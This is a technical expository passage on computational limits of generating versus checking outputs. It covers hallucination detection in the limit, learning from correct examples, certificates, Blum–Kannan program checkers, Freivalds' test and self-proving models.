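An estimate is often good enough. If we run a reasoning model 1,000 times and count how often it gives a particular answer, which amounts to the agreement check from the previous section, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points. That is easily small enough to distinguish an answer with a probability of 70% from one with 30%. Applying the birthday threshold of 1/364 would take more runs. With 10,000 runs, the standard error near that threshold is about 0.05 percentage points. No feasible number of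 runs could distinguish a probability of 1/2²⁵⁶ from zero, so for proofs, programs and other long outputs, the estimate will usually be zero.

Software that displays token probabilities can be misleading for reasoning models, because it shows the probability of the answer after one particular chain of reasoning. If that chain has already concluded that the birthday is 3 July, the probability of "3 July" may be close to 1 even if the date is wrong or most other chains would have ended with a different one.

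### Sampling, counting and evaluating probabilities

For a large class of problems, an efficient way to sample solutions also gives an efficient way to estimate their probabilities, and vice versa. In 1986, Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani showed that approximately counting a problem's solutions and sampling them almost uniformly are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor, if the problem is self-reducible. A problem is self-reducible if fixing part of a solution leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. SAT is self-reducible because setting one variable to true leaves a shorter formula in the remaining variables.

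Of the 11 assignments that satisfy the formula above, 8 have A true and 3 have A false. Someone who can count satisfying assignments can sample one by making A true with probability 8/11, counting again with A fixed, choosing B in the same way, and continuing until every letter has a value. Each satisfying assignment then comes up with probability 1/11.

Conversely, someone who can sample satisfying assignments can estimate how many there are. They draw many samples and find that A is true in about 8/11 of them. They fix A as true and sample from the smaller problem, where B is true half of the time, and then do the same for C and D. Multiplying the shares gives 8/11 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/11. This is the share of all solutions that a single assignment makes up, so there are about 11 solutions. Choosing the more common value at each step keeps every share at one half or more, so a moderate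 number of samples is enough to estimate each share accurately.

This equivalence doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, but it doesn't make either task easy. Both are NP-hard for SAT, though both are feasible for some other problems. Kalavasis and colleagues give the example of halfspaces, such as the set of all selections of items whose total weight stays below a limit. Efficient methods exist for approximately counting these selections, and therefore for sampling them. Requiring an exact total instead, as in the earlier puzzle, makes the problem NP-hard.

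The outputs of a pseudorandom generator don't form a self-reducible problem. Anyone can sample from the full set of outputs, but reducing scoring to sampling also requires samples of only those outputs that begin with a given string of bits. An efficient algorithm that could produce these samples for every starting string would give next-bit probabilities, and therefore a membership test. Efficient sampling leads to efficient scoring only if one can also sample efficiently after fixing part of the output.

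Kearns and colleagues' circuits of OR gates show that scoring can be hard even when checking is easy. Suppose three random bits A, B and C go into a circuit with two outputs, "A or B" and "B or C". Both outputs are 1 for five of the eight inputs, so that result has probability 5/8. For a larger circuit, computing this probability exactly means counting the inputs that satisfy all the OR conditions, which is #P-hard. Their result therefore assumes that #P-hard counting problems have no efficient algorithm.

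But checking whether the circuit could have produced a given output is simple. If an output bit is 0, all the inputs to its gate must be 0. We can set those inputs to 0 and all the others to 1, and the output is possible exactly when every remaining output bit comes out as 1. So a proof that a generator's probabilities are hard to compute doesn't by itself show that its outputs are hard to verify. The pseudorandom generator is a stronger example because even telling a zero probability from a positive one is hard.

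With digital signatures, as with Naor's distributions, evaluating an output's probability can be easier than generating outputs. The owner of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Suppose that each message has exactly one valid signature, and take the uniform distribution over correctly signed messages of ℓ bits. The probability of a message with its signature is 1/2^ℓ if the signature is valid and zero otherwise, so evaluating it takes one check. Producing new signed messages without the secret key would be forgery, which is assumed to be infeasible even for someone who has seen signatures on many random messages.

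Some assumption of this type is necessary. If P equalled NP, approximate counting would be easy, and anyone with an efficient evaluator could use approximate counting to sample one bit at a time, similar to the example with 11 assignments.

### When nobody can check and nobody can generate

Generating and checking are both hard when a model has to decrypt a message without the key. Kalai and colleagues consider two people who share a secret key that the model doesn't have. The prompt is "What is the decryption of h?", where h is the encrypted form of a random message. The valid replies are the original message and "I don't know". In the matching Is-It-Valid test, half of the items pair an encrypted text with the right message and half with a wrong one.

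Their definition of security uses a number β between 0 and 1. A classifier β-breaks the encryption if it misclassifies at most a share (1 − β)/2 of the test. A coin toss gets half of the items wrong, which corresponds to β = 0, while a perfect classifier corresponds to β = 1. Suppose that the classifier made from a model's probabilities does not β-break the encryption. Then 2·err_iiv is more than 1 − β, and the main inequality gives

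> err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(|M| − 1) − δ

where |M| is the number of possible messages. Each prompt has two valid replies and |M| − 1 errors, which is where the third term comes from.

Suppose there are 1,000,001 possible messages and no efficient classifier gets more than 50.5% of the test right, so β = 0.01. If the model's calibration gap δ is 0.02, it must give a wrong decryption at least 97% of the time. As with birthdays, it can avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but here that raises δ to 1.

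This argument needs an efficient classifier, because secure encryption is only guaranteed to resist efficient algorithms. It therefore applies directly to models whose probabilities are easy to compute, but a reasoning model's likelihood classifier may be too slow to count as an attack. A simpler argument works for reasoning models. If such a model decrypts correctly with probability q, an attacker can ask it to decrypt h and accept a proposed message only if it matches the reply. This accepts a fraction q of the right pairs and almost none of the wrong ones, so it misclassifies about (1 − q)/2 of the test pairs and q-breaks the encryption.

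The attacker checks a candidate answer by solving the problem again and comparing the results, which works whenever each prompt has one correct answer. Checking can therefore be hard for a task with a reliable, efficient generator only if the task has so many valid outputs that a new sample is unlikely to match the candidate. The pseudorandom generator meets this condition, and so do proofs and programs, although most programs and formal proofs can be checked in other ways.

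### Checking an output before it is finished

If checking is easy and generating is hard, one can sample outputs until one passes. How much computation this takes depends on whether the verifier can reject an output early. Botta and colleagues distinguish an ordinary verifier, which needs the complete output, from a process verifier, which accepts a partial output exactly when it can be completed validly. They measure computation by the number of times an algorithm queries the generator for a token.

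In the simplest example, the generator writes D random bits and the only valid output is D zeros. With an ordinary verifier, each attempt takes D calls and succeeds with probability 1/2ᴰ, so the expected total is D·2ᴰ calls. With a process verifier, the algorithm can redraw each bit until it gets a zero, which takes two calls on average, or 2D in total. For 20 bits, this reduces the expected number of calls from about 21 million to 40.

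Botta and colleagues also describe a task that is hard because the generator's behaviour is unknown. A valid output must contain an even number of ones, and the generator must be able to produce it. The generator writes the first D − 1 bits at random, then chooses the last bit to make the number of ones odd, or even if the first D − 1 bits match a secret string. Only one output is valid, and nothing but the secret string reveals which one. They state that any algorithm needs at least 2ᴰ⁻¹ calls on average. Trying the possible strings in random order would take only about half that many, so the stated bound seems to be too high by a factor of two, but the growth is exponential either way. For D = 41, half of the bound is about 550 billion calls.

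A process verifier, under the paper's definition, wouldn't help with this task. It checks only whether the number of ones can still end up even, which is true of every unfinished output, so it would accept all of them. To be useful, it would also need information about what the generator will do. The speed-up in the example with zeros therefore doesn't carry over to every task that is hard without a process verifier.

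Process verifiers, which check partial outputs, can also be much harder to build than verifiers that check complete ones. In the knapsack problem, checking a complete selection takes a few additions. Deciding whether a partial selection can still reach the right total is another knapsack problem, which is NP-hard in general. In practice, people train a network to estimate the answer. Botta and colleagues trained one to check test cases that CodeLlama was writing for Python functions. They found that letting the sampler erase its last few tokens after a rejection improved accuracy and diversity and took less computation than the usual sampling methods.

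Even a perfect process verifier changes how often different valid outputs appear. Suppose the generator writes three random bits, and an output is valid if it contains at least one zero. Seven strings are valid, so generating complete strings and discarding any that are invalid gives each valid string a probability of 1/7. A process verifier accepts any first two bits, but allows only a zero after "11". The string 110 therefore has a probability of 1/4, and the other six have 1/8 each. This doesn't matter to someone who needs one correct proof, but it does if the outputs must keep the original model's frequencies, for example to measure its calibration.

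### Which half is hard

In the table below, "easy" means an efficient algorithm exists. The last column gives the reason for the difficulty or the assumption it depends on.

| Task | Generating | Checking | Reason or assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply two numbers | Easy | Easy | None needed |
| Choose weights that add up to an exact total | Hard | Easy | P ≠ NP |
| Factor a given large number | Hard | Easy | Factoring is hard |
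| Sign a new message without the secret key | Hard | Easy | The signature scheme is secure |
| Produce an output of a pseudorandom generator | Easy | Hard, even for typical strings | One-way functions exist |
| Write satisfiable formulas, with every one possible | Easy | Hard for some formulas | P ≠ NP |
| Produce an output of a circuit of OR gates | Easy | Easy, but its exact probability is hard to compute | #P-hard counting has no efficient algorithm |
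| Decrypt a message without the key | Hard | Hard | The encryption is secure |
| State a birthday that isn't in the training data | Hard | Hard | The information is missing |

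## What can be checked after seeing only correct examples

Unlike birthdays, many valid outputs follow a pattern, and a learner trained on enough of them can produce new ones. It may still be unable to recognize errors, because its training included no examples of them. A language model in pretraining is in roughly this position, since its data contain a great deal of human-written text but no matching collection of false statements labelled as false.

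### Producing valid outputs without knowing the rule

In 1967 Mark Gold proposed a model of learning from correct examples that puts no limit on time or memory. An adversary chooses the set of valid outputs, V, from a list of candidate sets that the learner knows. It then shows the members of V one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every member. After each example, the learner names one of the candidates, without being told whether it is right. The learner identifies V in the limit if, from some point on, it always names the right set. Gold proved that identification is impossible even for some simple lists of candidates. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which lists allow it, and few do.

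In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) instead asked the learner to output a valid string that hadn't appeared yet after each example. They proved that an algorithm can do this with only finitely many errors for any list of infinite sets, even an infinitely long one.

Suppose V, the set of correct outputs, could be all the natural numbers or all of them except one. A generator can always name a number larger than any it has seen or named. It then makes at most one error, because it never repeats a number and V is missing at most one.

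Identifying V is impossible here. The adversary can withhold 1 and show 2, 3, 4 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "everything except 1", or it would fail when that is the correct set. The adversary then shows 1 and starts withholding a larger number. The learner must eventually guess that this number is missing, and then the adversary shows it too. If this continues forever, every number appears, so V is the full set, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

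*On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) summarizes Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm, which discards every candidate that lacks one of the examples. From the remaining candidates, it builds a chain in which each set is a subset of every remaining candidate earlier on the list. V eventually joins this chain, because the algorithm discards each earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of V once the adversary shows a string that candidate lacks, and the earlier candidates that remain all contain V. The algorithm outputs unseen strings from the last set it has reached in the chain. After enough examples, this set is either V or a subset of V.

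If the list starts with the full set, followed by the sets without 1, without 2 and so on, the chain consists of the full set and the set without the smallest number that hasn't appeared. The algorithm therefore avoids the smallest unseen number, without ever determining whether V is missing a number. If 7 is missing, it becomes the smallest unseen number once 1 to 6 have appeared, and the algorithm never outputs it again. If nothing is missing, the algorithm needlessly avoids one number at a time.

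The last set in the chain can also serve as a verifier. In this case, after finitely many examples, it accepts no errors and rejects at most one valid number at a time. So correct examples alone allow a conservative check in the long run, but nobody can tell when it has become reliable. For other lists, the sets in the chain may keep shrinking until the verifier rejects nearly all of V. Finding these sets can also be a problem. *Language Generation with Replay* (2026) proves that no deterministic learner can always name a suitable set if it can only ask whether particular strings belong to particular candidates. Such questions are enough for Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator to name single strings.

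Generating and checking differ even when there are only two candidates for V. Suppose V is either all strings or all strings of even length. A generator can output even-length strings and be right without seeing any examples. A verifier asked about an odd-length string can't be sure if it has seen only even-length examples, however many there were.

### Detecting errors in a generator

*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that receives the members of V one at a time, as in Gold's model, and can query whether a given generator could output any particular string. The detector has to decide, in the limit, whether everything the generator could output is valid.

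Suppose the generator can output every natural number, and V contains either all the natural numbers or all but one. The adversary can withhold numbers as before. Each time, the detector must report an error, because the withheld number may be missing from V. The detector can therefore report errors infinitely often even though the generator makes none.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector exists for a family of sets exactly when identification is possible. Someone who can identify V can build a detector by checking more and more of the generator's possible outputs against the current guess. Conversely, someone who has a detector can identify V by running it on each candidate set as if the set were a generator's output, then naming the first candidate that contains all the examples so far and in which the detector finds no errors. Eventually, the examples rule out candidates that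 lack part of V, and the detector rules out those that contain all of V and something else.

Their illustration seems to be wrong, although the theorem doesn't depend on it. The candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, and so on, and they conclude that no detector exists. But the smallest positive multiple of k is k itself, so a learner that always guesses "the multiples of the smallest number so far" is right as soon as k appears. This family therefore has a detector.

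The theorem also doesn't rule out checking a single answer in the limit. A detector can reject the answer until it appears among the examples and accept it from then on. Such a detector only looks answers up, so it rejects every correct answer it hasn't seen yet. The difficulty is in judging infinitely many possible outputs from finitely many examples.

Detection becomes possible in the limit for every numbered list of candidate sets if the examples include labelled errors. Suppose every possible string eventually appears with a correct label, "valid" or "error". The detector reports a problem if the generator could output any string labelled as an error so far, and otherwise reports none. A report of a problem is final, but the next label could overturn a report of none.

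Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. It is good support for collecting labelled errors, but weak evidence about any particular training method, because the proof assumes that everything is labelled correctly. They leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether it would still work if some labels were wrong.

### Covering all the valid outputs

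Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator avoids errors partly by leaving out valid strings. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a generator could avoid errors and also have breadth, meaning it can output every valid string it hasn't seen in training. In their main setting, the examples are random draws from V, and the probability of failure has to approach zero as the number of examples grows.

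They proved that learning to generate with full breadth and no errors is impossible for every family that can't be identified in the limit, provided that some procedure can always determine whether the generator could output a given string. This condition matters because the generator and the procedure would together form a perfect verifier for unseen strings, which one could use to compare V with the candidates and identify it.

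The proviso holds for next-token models, since the token probabilities in an ordinary one determine the answer. The theorem allows the procedure to take any finite amount of time, so it also covers generators whose outputs nobody could check in practice.

Allowing the generator to miss finitely many valid strings doesn't help if it must also settle on a fixed set of outputs. The generator that avoids the smallest unseen number misses only one number at a time, but when V is the full set, it never settles on which number to avoid. If the generator is also given labelled errors, it can achieve full breadth without errors for every numbered list.

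A generator can cover a large part of V without seeing labelled errors. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes an algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei that makes finitely many errors and covers at least half of V, measured by density. No deterministic algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary who chooses the examples may present the other half first.

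Panigrahi and colleagues also allow errors to continue forever at a limited rate. This doesn't expand what is possible for numbered lists, where finitely many errors are always enough, but it does for families too large to number. For every positive error rate, there is a family that an algorithm can generate at that rate but at no lower one. There is also a family for which the adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a valid string. Any collection of rules that people can write down fits on a numbered list, so these extreme cases probably matter less in practice than the time it takes to stop making errors. *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (2026) analyzes endless errors in terms of precision and recall.

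### The number of mistakes before success

A generator that errs on its first ten outputs and one that errs on its first ten billion both succeed in the limit. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* (2026) therefore counts the mistakes. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On Computational Hardness of Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, used this count to show how much depends on computation. They start with a table of random entries, like this small one:

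| Row | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 00 |
| 01 | 11 | 00 | 10 | 01 |
| 10 | 01 | 11 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 00 | 01 | 10 | 10 |

The adversary secretly picks a row, and a valid output is a position and that row's entry at that position. Before seeing any examples, a generator can output "position 3, entry 10", which is right for every row. If the first example is "position 1, entry 01", only rows 00 and 10 remain, and "position 2, entry 11" is valid in both. The rows are infinitely long, so the remaining rows keep agreeing at further positions. If the generator can search without limit, it never makes a mistake. Yet at the start it can't tell whether "position 4, entry 10" is valid, so it generates perfectly without being able to verify.

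The search quickly becomes impractical. With ten-bit labels and entries, the table has 1,024 rows, which all agree at only about one position in 2¹⁰²³⁰. Li and colleagues proved that any generator limited to a polynomial number of table lookups per output makes exponentially many mistakes, on average, for some choice of row. The proof assumes a truly random table that everyone can consult, and they leave open whether an ordinary computable function could replace it.

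### What a learner can safely accept

Suppose V is the set of points inside an unknown rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. After seeing some random points from V, a learner can accept everything inside the smallest such rectangle that contains them. This rectangle lies within V, so the learner never accepts an invalid point. With more examples, it rejects fewer valid points.

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form of this idea. The closure of the examples is the set of points that belong to every candidate containing all the examples. A learner that accepts only the closure makes no false positives, as long as V is one of the candidates. A long-known theorem gives the condition under which a limited number of examples is enough to make this learner accurate, whatever the distribution of the points it has to classify: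 the family of all finite intersections of candidates must have finite VC dimension.

For the sets of natural numbers with at most one number missing, the closure contains only the examples, because any unseen number might be the missing one. It is therefore useless for checking new outputs. The family has a VC dimension of 1, so it is very easy to learn from examples labelled correct or incorrect, and a single labelled error would identify V. But intersections of these sets can leave out any finite collection of numbers, so their VC dimension is infinite. If half of a verifier's candidates are the missing number and the rest are valid numbers it hasn't seen, then accepting all unseen numbers and rejecting all of them are each wrong half the time.

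In proper learning, the verifier must be one of the candidates. Suppose V contains all the even numbers and exactly one odd number, and the learner has seen only even numbers. The closure is the set of even numbers, which isn't a candidate, so a proper learner has to accept some odd number too. If it picks one of 100 odd numbers at random, it accepts any particular wrong number at most 1% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a randomized proper learner exists exactly when the original family has finite VC dimension and allows the risk of error to be spread in this way.

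A learner that makes no random choices and sees only the number 2 would always add the same odd number, and an adversary could make that number the most common error. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) describes a family for which the standard axioms of mathematics don't settle whether a deterministic proper learner exists. This happens only with enormous sets of possible points. Texts of finite length can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for sets of that size the paper gives an exact condition for when such a learner exists.

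### A good classifier may not give a good generator

*Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) studies when correct examples are enough to build a generator, rather than a verifier, in a reasonable amount of time. The learner receives random assignments that satisfy an unknown formula and must produce a sampler whose outputs are distributed almost uniformly over all the satisfying assignments. "Almost" means that the sampler's distribution has a small total variation distance from the uniform one. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of outputs.

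This is stricter than the usual standard for a classifier, which is to be right on nearly all random strings. Suppose only 1,000 of the roughly 1.07 billion 30-bit strings are valid.

| Classifier | Share of all strings misclassified | Errors among random strings it accepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects everything | 0.00009% | It accepts none |
| Accepts all valid strings and a million errors | 0.09% | 99.9% |
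| Accepts all valid strings and ten errors | 0.0000009% | 1% |

A classifier needs only a small additive error, measured against all 1.07 billion strings, while a sampler needs a small multiplicative error, measured against the 1,000 valid ones. The classifier that accepts a million invalid strings would also misclassify only about 0.05% of the Is-It-Valid test. The converse of Kalai and colleagues' theorem is therefore false, since a classifier that does well on that test doesn't guarantee a low generative error rate.

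A learner can recover some rules from correct examples alone. One case is a 3-CNF formula, which joins clauses of up to three variables by "and", as in (A or not B or C) and (A or not D). The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes each one that some satisfying assignment violates. For instance, an example with A false, B true and C false rules out "A or not B or C". With 30 variables there are 32,480 possible clauses of exactly three different variables, which is a manageable number. Correct examples never violate the formula's own clauses, so those clauses all survive and the resulting verifier accepts no invalid assignments. It may reject some valid ones at first, but this becomes rare as the number of examples grows.

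De and colleagues showed that learning to generate satisfying assignments of 3-CNF formulas from examples is infeasible if certain digital signature schemes are secure. A formula can express the condition that a message carries a correct signature. Its random satisfying assignments are then random signed messages, and a learner that could produce new ones could forge signatures. So although correct examples are enough to learn an efficient verifier for these formulas, they are not enough to learn an efficient generator. For other classes of formula, including halfspaces, De and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a generator.

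They also found that neither this inverse problem nor the forward problem of sampling when the formula is known is always harder. Message authentication codes are like signatures, except that the signer and checker share a secret key. In a class based on these codes, sampling is easy for someone who knows the key, but learning to sample after seeing only tagged messages is infeasible if the codes are secure.

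In the opposite case, the correct outputs are the ways to relabel a network's nodes without changing its connections. Generating random relabellings of this kind from the network alone is hard if no efficient algorithm can tell whether two networks have the same structure. But applying one valid relabelling after another gives another valid one, so a learner can combine a few random examples to produce the rest. Standard algorithms for permutation groups can also test whether a new relabelling belongs to the set, so the examples are enough both to generate correct outputs and to verify them.

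### Using bad guesses as examples of errors

De and colleagues' method for learning to sample uses an online learner, which classifies strings one at a time and is told the right answer after each. The learner must make only a moderate number of mistakes, even if an adversary picks the strings. Kalavasis and colleagues, in the 2026 work that contains the toy pseudorandom generator, proved that learning to sample doesn't always require such a learner. If one-way functions exist, there is a class for which learning to sample is easy but online learning is infeasible.

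In this class, each valid string has an index. From any valid string, anyone can compute all the valid strings with higher indices, but not those with lower ones. A learner keeps the example with the lowest index and generates by computing random strings with higher indices. It can verify a candidate with a higher index by computing the string at that index and checking that they match. It has to reject candidates with lower indices. With 999 random examples, it would wrongly reject about one valid string in 1,000 on average and would never accept an invalid one. An adversary who presents valid strings in order of decreasing index can make it wrongly reject each new one, because that string's index is lower than any the learner has seen. This class therefore has a generator and a verifier that works well on typical outputs, but no verifier that withstands candidates chosen to defeat it.

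Kalavasis and colleagues also found a method that replaces the online learner with a simpler tool, which finds any rule in the class that fits a batch of labelled examples. It starts from correct examples and makes its own examples of errors:

1. Find a rule that accepts all the correct examples. It may accept far too many other strings as well.
2. Draw random strings that the rule accepts, and label them all as errors.
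3. Find another rule that accepts the correct examples and rejects these supposed errors.
4. From now on, accept only strings that every rule so far accepts, and return to step 2.

With high probability, each round at least halves the number of accepted strings. In the example with 1,000 valid strings of 30 bits, suppose the first rule accepts everything and each round exactly halves what remains. After five rounds, about 34 million strings are left, and one in 34,000 is valid. After ten rounds, about one in 1,000 is valid. A batch of 100 supposed errors would then contain a valid string about 9% of the time, so the method has to stop around this point. A second learning algorithm, which needs only averages over examples, removes most of the remaining errors.

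The method needs no human labels because its early guesses are nearly always wrong, so all of them can be labeled as errors. These labels become less reliable as the guesses improve. A modern language model is often right, so labeling all of its outputs as errors would mislabel many correct ones.

This requires sampling strings that satisfy up to n rules at once, where n is the length of the strings, which can be much harder than sampling from a single rule. Fewer rules are enough if the class can be learned with few examples of errors. But some extra requirement is unavoidable if signature schemes with exactly one valid signature per message are secure. In that case, there is a class for which it is easy to fit a rule to labelled examples and to sample and count the strings that any known rule accepts, yet no efficient algorithm can use correct examples to learn to sample. OpenAI's GPT-6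 Astra found the construction behind this result in October 2026.

### Asking whether outputs are valid

When correct examples aren't enough, a learner can ask an expert or a program whether particular outputs are valid. Estimating a generator's error rate this way takes few checks. If 299 random outputs are all valid, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. This doesn't show which of the remaining outputs are wrong.

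*Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) studies how many questions about whether an output is valid a learner must ask to find a generator that fits the data well and almost never makes errors. The number can depend on whether the generator has to come from a fixed family. Suppose a family has a million models, each of which outputs 0 half the time and its own special number the other half. Only one of the special numbers is valid, and all the training examples are 0. Finding the one model that makes no errors takes about 500,000 questions on average. A learner that can choose a generator outside the family needs no questions, because it can output 0 every time.

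More generally, Hanneke and colleagues proved that a learner restricted to the family may need exponentially many questions, while an unrestricted learner needs only polynomially many. Their unrestricted method repeatedly finds the best-fitting model that avoids all known errors, draws outputs from it, and uses questions to check whether they are valid. It then adds any invalid outputs to the known errors.

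*Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) gives conditions under which far fewer questions are enough. Let |Q| be the number of models in the family, ε₁ the allowed loss in fit and ε₂ the allowed error rate. The last column below uses ln |Q| = 100, ε₁ = 0.1, ε₂ = 0.01 and D = 10, and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

| Assumption | Questions needed, roughly | Example |
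| --- | --- | --- |
| None about the data or the valid outputs | ln \|Q\| / (ε₁²ε₂) | 1,000,000 |
| The valid outputs form a set from a family of VC dimension D, and every model that fits well is valid at least a fixed share of the time | D/ε₂ | 1,000 |
| The family contains the true distribution of the data | None | 0 |

The case with no questions still needs about ln |Q| / min(ε₁², ε₂) correct examples, which is a lot for arbitrary facts such as birthdays. There are 365ᵐ possible lists of birthdays for m people, so ln |Q| is about 5.9m, and an error rate of 1% would require roughly 590 examples per person. This fits the earlier result that facts seen only once lead to errors.

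In the case with D/ε₂ questions, Rittler and Chaudhuri use the answers to estimate which outputs are valid and then restrict the generator to those. They get a reliable generator by first building a verifier from labelled outputs rather than from the generator's own probabilities.

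## Requiring evidence that can be checked

Many outputs that are hard to check by themselves become easy to check with a suitable certificate. For example, the seed of a pseudorandom generator is a certificate for its output, because anyone who has the seed can run the generator once and compare the results. When no short certificate is known, a verifier can ask the system that produced the output more questions and check whether the answers are consistent.

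### Answers that come with a certificate

Someone asked Mathematica 4.2, a mathematics program, for the smallest x that satisfies both x = 1 and x = 2. It answered 2, although no such x exists. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms*, a talk on unreliable software, uses this example to argue that users cannot know whether a program's answer is right. In *Certifying Algorithms*, Mehlhorn proposes that programs return every answer with a "witness" that users can easily check. In the Mathematica example, the witness could be an instruction to subtract the first equation from the second, which gives 0 = 1 and proves that the equations have no solution.

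Greatest common divisors also have good certificates. Suppose a program says that the greatest common divisor of 1,001 and 357 is 7. Two divisions confirm that 7 divides both numbers, but they don't rule out a larger divisor. The program can do so by supplying the numbers 5 and −14, because

> 5 × 1,001 − 14 × 357 = 7

A program can prove that 7 is the greatest common divisor of 1,001 and 357 by giving a certificate, the equation 5 × 1,001 − 14 × 357 = 7. Any number that divides both 1,001 and 357 also divides the left side, so it divides 7 and can't be larger than 7. Dividing 1,001 and 357 by 7 confirms that 7 is a common divisor. Nobody can produce a certificate that passes both checks for a wrong answer. To support the answer 1, for example, a program would need integers a and b for which 1,001a + 357b = 1, but the left side is always a multiple of 7.

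A written explanation isn't a certificate in this sense, because a language model can write a convincing explanation of a wrong answer.

### Using a program to check its own answer

A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the nodes of one gives the other. A program that outputs "isomorphic" can supply the relabelling as a certificate, but it's less clear what it could supply with the output "not isomorphic". A graph with 20 nodes has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings, too many to rule out one at a time.

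Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, first presented in 1989, solve this problem by asking the same untrusted program about other graphs. Their program checker receives a program P, one input x and a number k. It can run P on any inputs, and it has to meet two conditions:

- If P is correct on every input, the checker accepts P(x) with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.
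- If P(x) is wrong, the checker reports a bug with a probability of at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ.

If P(x) is right but P makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may give either verdict. The checker must also run much faster than P, not counting its calls to P, so that it can't simply solve the problem itself. It gives only a verdict and doesn't recover the right answer, as self-correction (described earlier) does. But it catches a wrong answer however often P is wrong, and self-correction requires P to be right on most inputs.

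When P says that graphs G and H are isomorphic, the checker uses P to find the relabelling:

1. Attach a marker to node 1 of G, such as a large cluster of extra nodes that are all joined to each other.
2. Attach the same marker to each node of H in turn, until P says that the two marked graphs are isomorphic. That node of H is the match for node 1. If P never says so, report a bug.
3. Leave the markers in place and match the other nodes in the same way, using a cluster of a different size for each.
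4. Go through the edges to check that the relabelling turns G into H. Accept if it does, and report a bug if it doesn't.

For graphs with n nodes, this takes at most n(n + 1)/2 calls to P, or 55 for ten nodes. The checker never accepts a false claim that two graphs are isomorphic, because the last step doesn't rely on P.

When P says that the graphs are not isomorphic, the checker runs k rounds of a different test:

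1. Toss a coin, and choose G for heads or H for tails.
2. Shuffle the labels of the chosen graph at random. Call the result K.
3. Ask P whether G and K are isomorphic.
4. Report a bug if P says no after heads or yes after tails.

The checker accepts P's answer if P passes every round, which a correct program always does. Suppose P is wrong, because G is the path 1–2–3–4 and H is the path 2–4–1–3. A path of four nodes has 12 labellings, and the shuffle produces each with probability 1/12 whichever graph the coin chose. K therefore contains no information about the coin, and P gives the expected reply only half of the time, whatever method it uses. It passes k rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is less than 0.1% for ten rounds and less than one in a million for 20.

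The coin tosses have to stay secret from P, because a language model acting as P would pass every round if it could read the checker's notes.

### A check that needs no help

For some problems, the verifier can check an answer without asking anything. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test of whether a matrix C is the product of two n × n matrices A and B. The verifier picks a column r of n random zeros and ones, then compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is right, the two are always equal.

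Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a program gives 51 instead of 50. There are four possible choices of r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Misses the error |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Finds the error |
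| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Finds the error |

One round misses an error with probability at most one half, even for large matrices. If C is wrong in column j, changing the jth entry of r from 0 to 1 while keeping the other entries the same changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr, so the difference can't be zero both times. After k rounds, the probability of accepting a wrong product is at most 1/2ᵏ, the same as for the graph checker.

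The two checkers take very different amounts of computation. Each round of Freivalds' test takes about 3n² multiplications, while multiplying the matrices by the schoolbook method takes n³. For n = 1,000, 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. Each round of the graph checker takes about n² steps to shuffle the labels, plus a full run of P. Using 20 rounds to check a claim that two graphs are not isomorphic therefore takes about 20 times as much computation as getting the answer did.

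### Models that prove their own answers

In an interactive proof, the verifier can ask an untrusted prover any kind of question, not only more instances of the same problem. The verifier must be efficient, but the prover can have unlimited computing power. The proof system must be complete, meaning that some honest prover always convinces the verifier of a right answer. It must also be sound, meaning that no prover can convince the verifier of a wrong answer with probability above some small number s. Around 1990, Adi Shamir proved that such systems exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These problems include every problem in NP and probably many harder ones.

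*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains language models to be the prover. A person writes the verifier and proves that it is sound. A model is "β-Self-Proving" if, on a random input, it convinces the verifier that its answer is correct with probability at least β. Since the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is right with probability at least β − s.

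β is an average over inputs, but soundness holds for each input separately. If a sound verifier accepts the answer, the user can rely on it without trusting the model. This also deals with the generator's own errors, which a likelihood or agreement threshold can miss however strict it is.

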